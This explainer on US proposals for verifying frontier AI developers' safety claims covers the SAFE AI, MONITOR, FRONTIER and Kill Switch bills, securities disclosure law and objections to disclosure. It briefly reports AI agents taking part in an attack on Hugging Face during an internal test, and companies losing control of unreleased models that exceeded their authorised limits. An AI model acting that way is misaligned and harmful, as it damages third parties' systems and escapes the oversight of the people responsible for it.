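An auditor of internal controls may be able to confirm that a developer ran every test its procedures require, but that wouldn't show that the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one that causes trouble. METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor's value to the public will depend partly on whether it must accept similar terms.

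### How the bills in Congress would check claims

By December 2026 Congress had several rival proposals, and they differ most in who would examine the models.

| Proposal | Who would examine a model | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | The commerce secretary could block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without federal approval |
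| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | The government could restrict development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA), before release or after substantial modification | The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department could ask a federal judge to halt the model |

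Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills. It would close much of the gap for unreleased models, because evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could deploy it. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

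Targeted News Service reports that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require approval before a model is released, but its evaluators would come from independent organisations. These organisations can hire specialists more freely than a government agency can, but may depend on developers for their income. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, his bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so some models might be released unexamined if the agency were understaffed.

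Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, it defines catastrophic risk using SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Licensed assessors would examine companies' practices and how they respond to risks (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the state laws would be replaced at once, while a private market of assessors would take years to develop. Until then, there might be nobody checking developers. Trahan has since outlined a revision that would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, but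 Obernolte hasn't signed on to it.

Anthropic's draft also uses the 50-person and $1 billion figures, and would let the government block a model only if a harm on that scale were foreseeable and near-term. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that registered evaluators would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. No other agency could suspend a model. The department would have to prove its case to a judge, which would guard against arbitrary decisions, but the developer would understand the system far better than the department did.

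Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline he published on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal to require developers to disclose material safety risks and give auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents. Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that executives certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury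 (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The threat of prosecution would give executives a reason to be truthful about what they know, but it wouldn't help them discover what their models can do.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill would not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

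Several proposals deal with AI's part in building new models.

- The revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for this work, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes, would have a federal centre, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), track how far AI systems can develop later models by themselves.
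- The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight.

Officials can enforce such limits only if they can measure what they limit, and for now they would have to rely on companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's 26%.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump remains president. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects this division to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

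### What a listed developer owes investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, so it also has duties under US securities law. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the material risks to its business in a prospectus and then report every quarter. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. A 10% chance that regulators will halt a product worth $20 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, so investors would want to know about it. A company of that size could probably leave out a 50% chance of a $10 million fine, since the expected loss is only $5 million.

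These rules are stricter about misleading statements than about silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule just by saying nothing, even if the information is material, but can break it by telling a half-truth. So a developer that never mentions how its unreleased models behave may be safe, while one that tells investors its models stay within their authorised limits, knowing they often don't, could be sued. The rules for a prospectus are tougher, because investors can also sue if it omits a material fact the law requires it to state.

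Listed companies must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data. It wouldn't obviously apply if a developer's model broke into someone else's systems, though the company might have to disclose the resulting legal risk.

A listed company's financial auditors check its accounts, but nobody routinely verifies its statements about AI. However, shareholders who sue can sometimes obtain internal documents, and officials can compare what a developer tells investors with what it tells safety regulators. A company that described its model as powerful to investors and harmless to regulators would leave evidence of the contradiction. The main limitation is that the materiality standard protects investors, so a danger to the public that is unlikely to cost the company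 money may never appear in its filings.

### Objections to disclosure laws

Developers' most obvious objection is that disclosure gives away trade secrets. A rival could learn a lot from a description of how a company trained its model, but much less from the result of a test of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. SB 53 mostly requires the second kind of disclosure, and it lets developers make redactions. IBM's high score on Stanford's transparency index also suggests that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business, though IBM has less to lose than a developer with the world's strongest model.

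Security is a more serious concern, and the risk of misuse is a good reason to keep reports confidential and delay publication. But an office that collects reports on the most dangerous unreleased models is likely to attract spies, and when the reports are confidential, the public has to trust officials as well as developers. California's approach relies heavily on that trust because it keeps the reports secret without giving officials the means to check them.

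Critics who want stronger laws doubt that disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law falls far short of protecting the public from catastrophic risks. After the incidents of summer 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards.

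A written report can be useful even if nobody checks it at the time, because it commits the developer to a definite claim that a later leak, incident or whistleblower may contradict. SB 53 makes some false claims punishable. But this helps only if contrary evidence comes out, which may never happen for a model that stays inside the company.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, argues that the most important requirements, including risk evaluations, comparable reports and third-party audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. No auditor can currently certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But an auditor with access to a company's records could check which snapshot the developer tested, whether the published results match the logs, and when the company discovered an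 incident.
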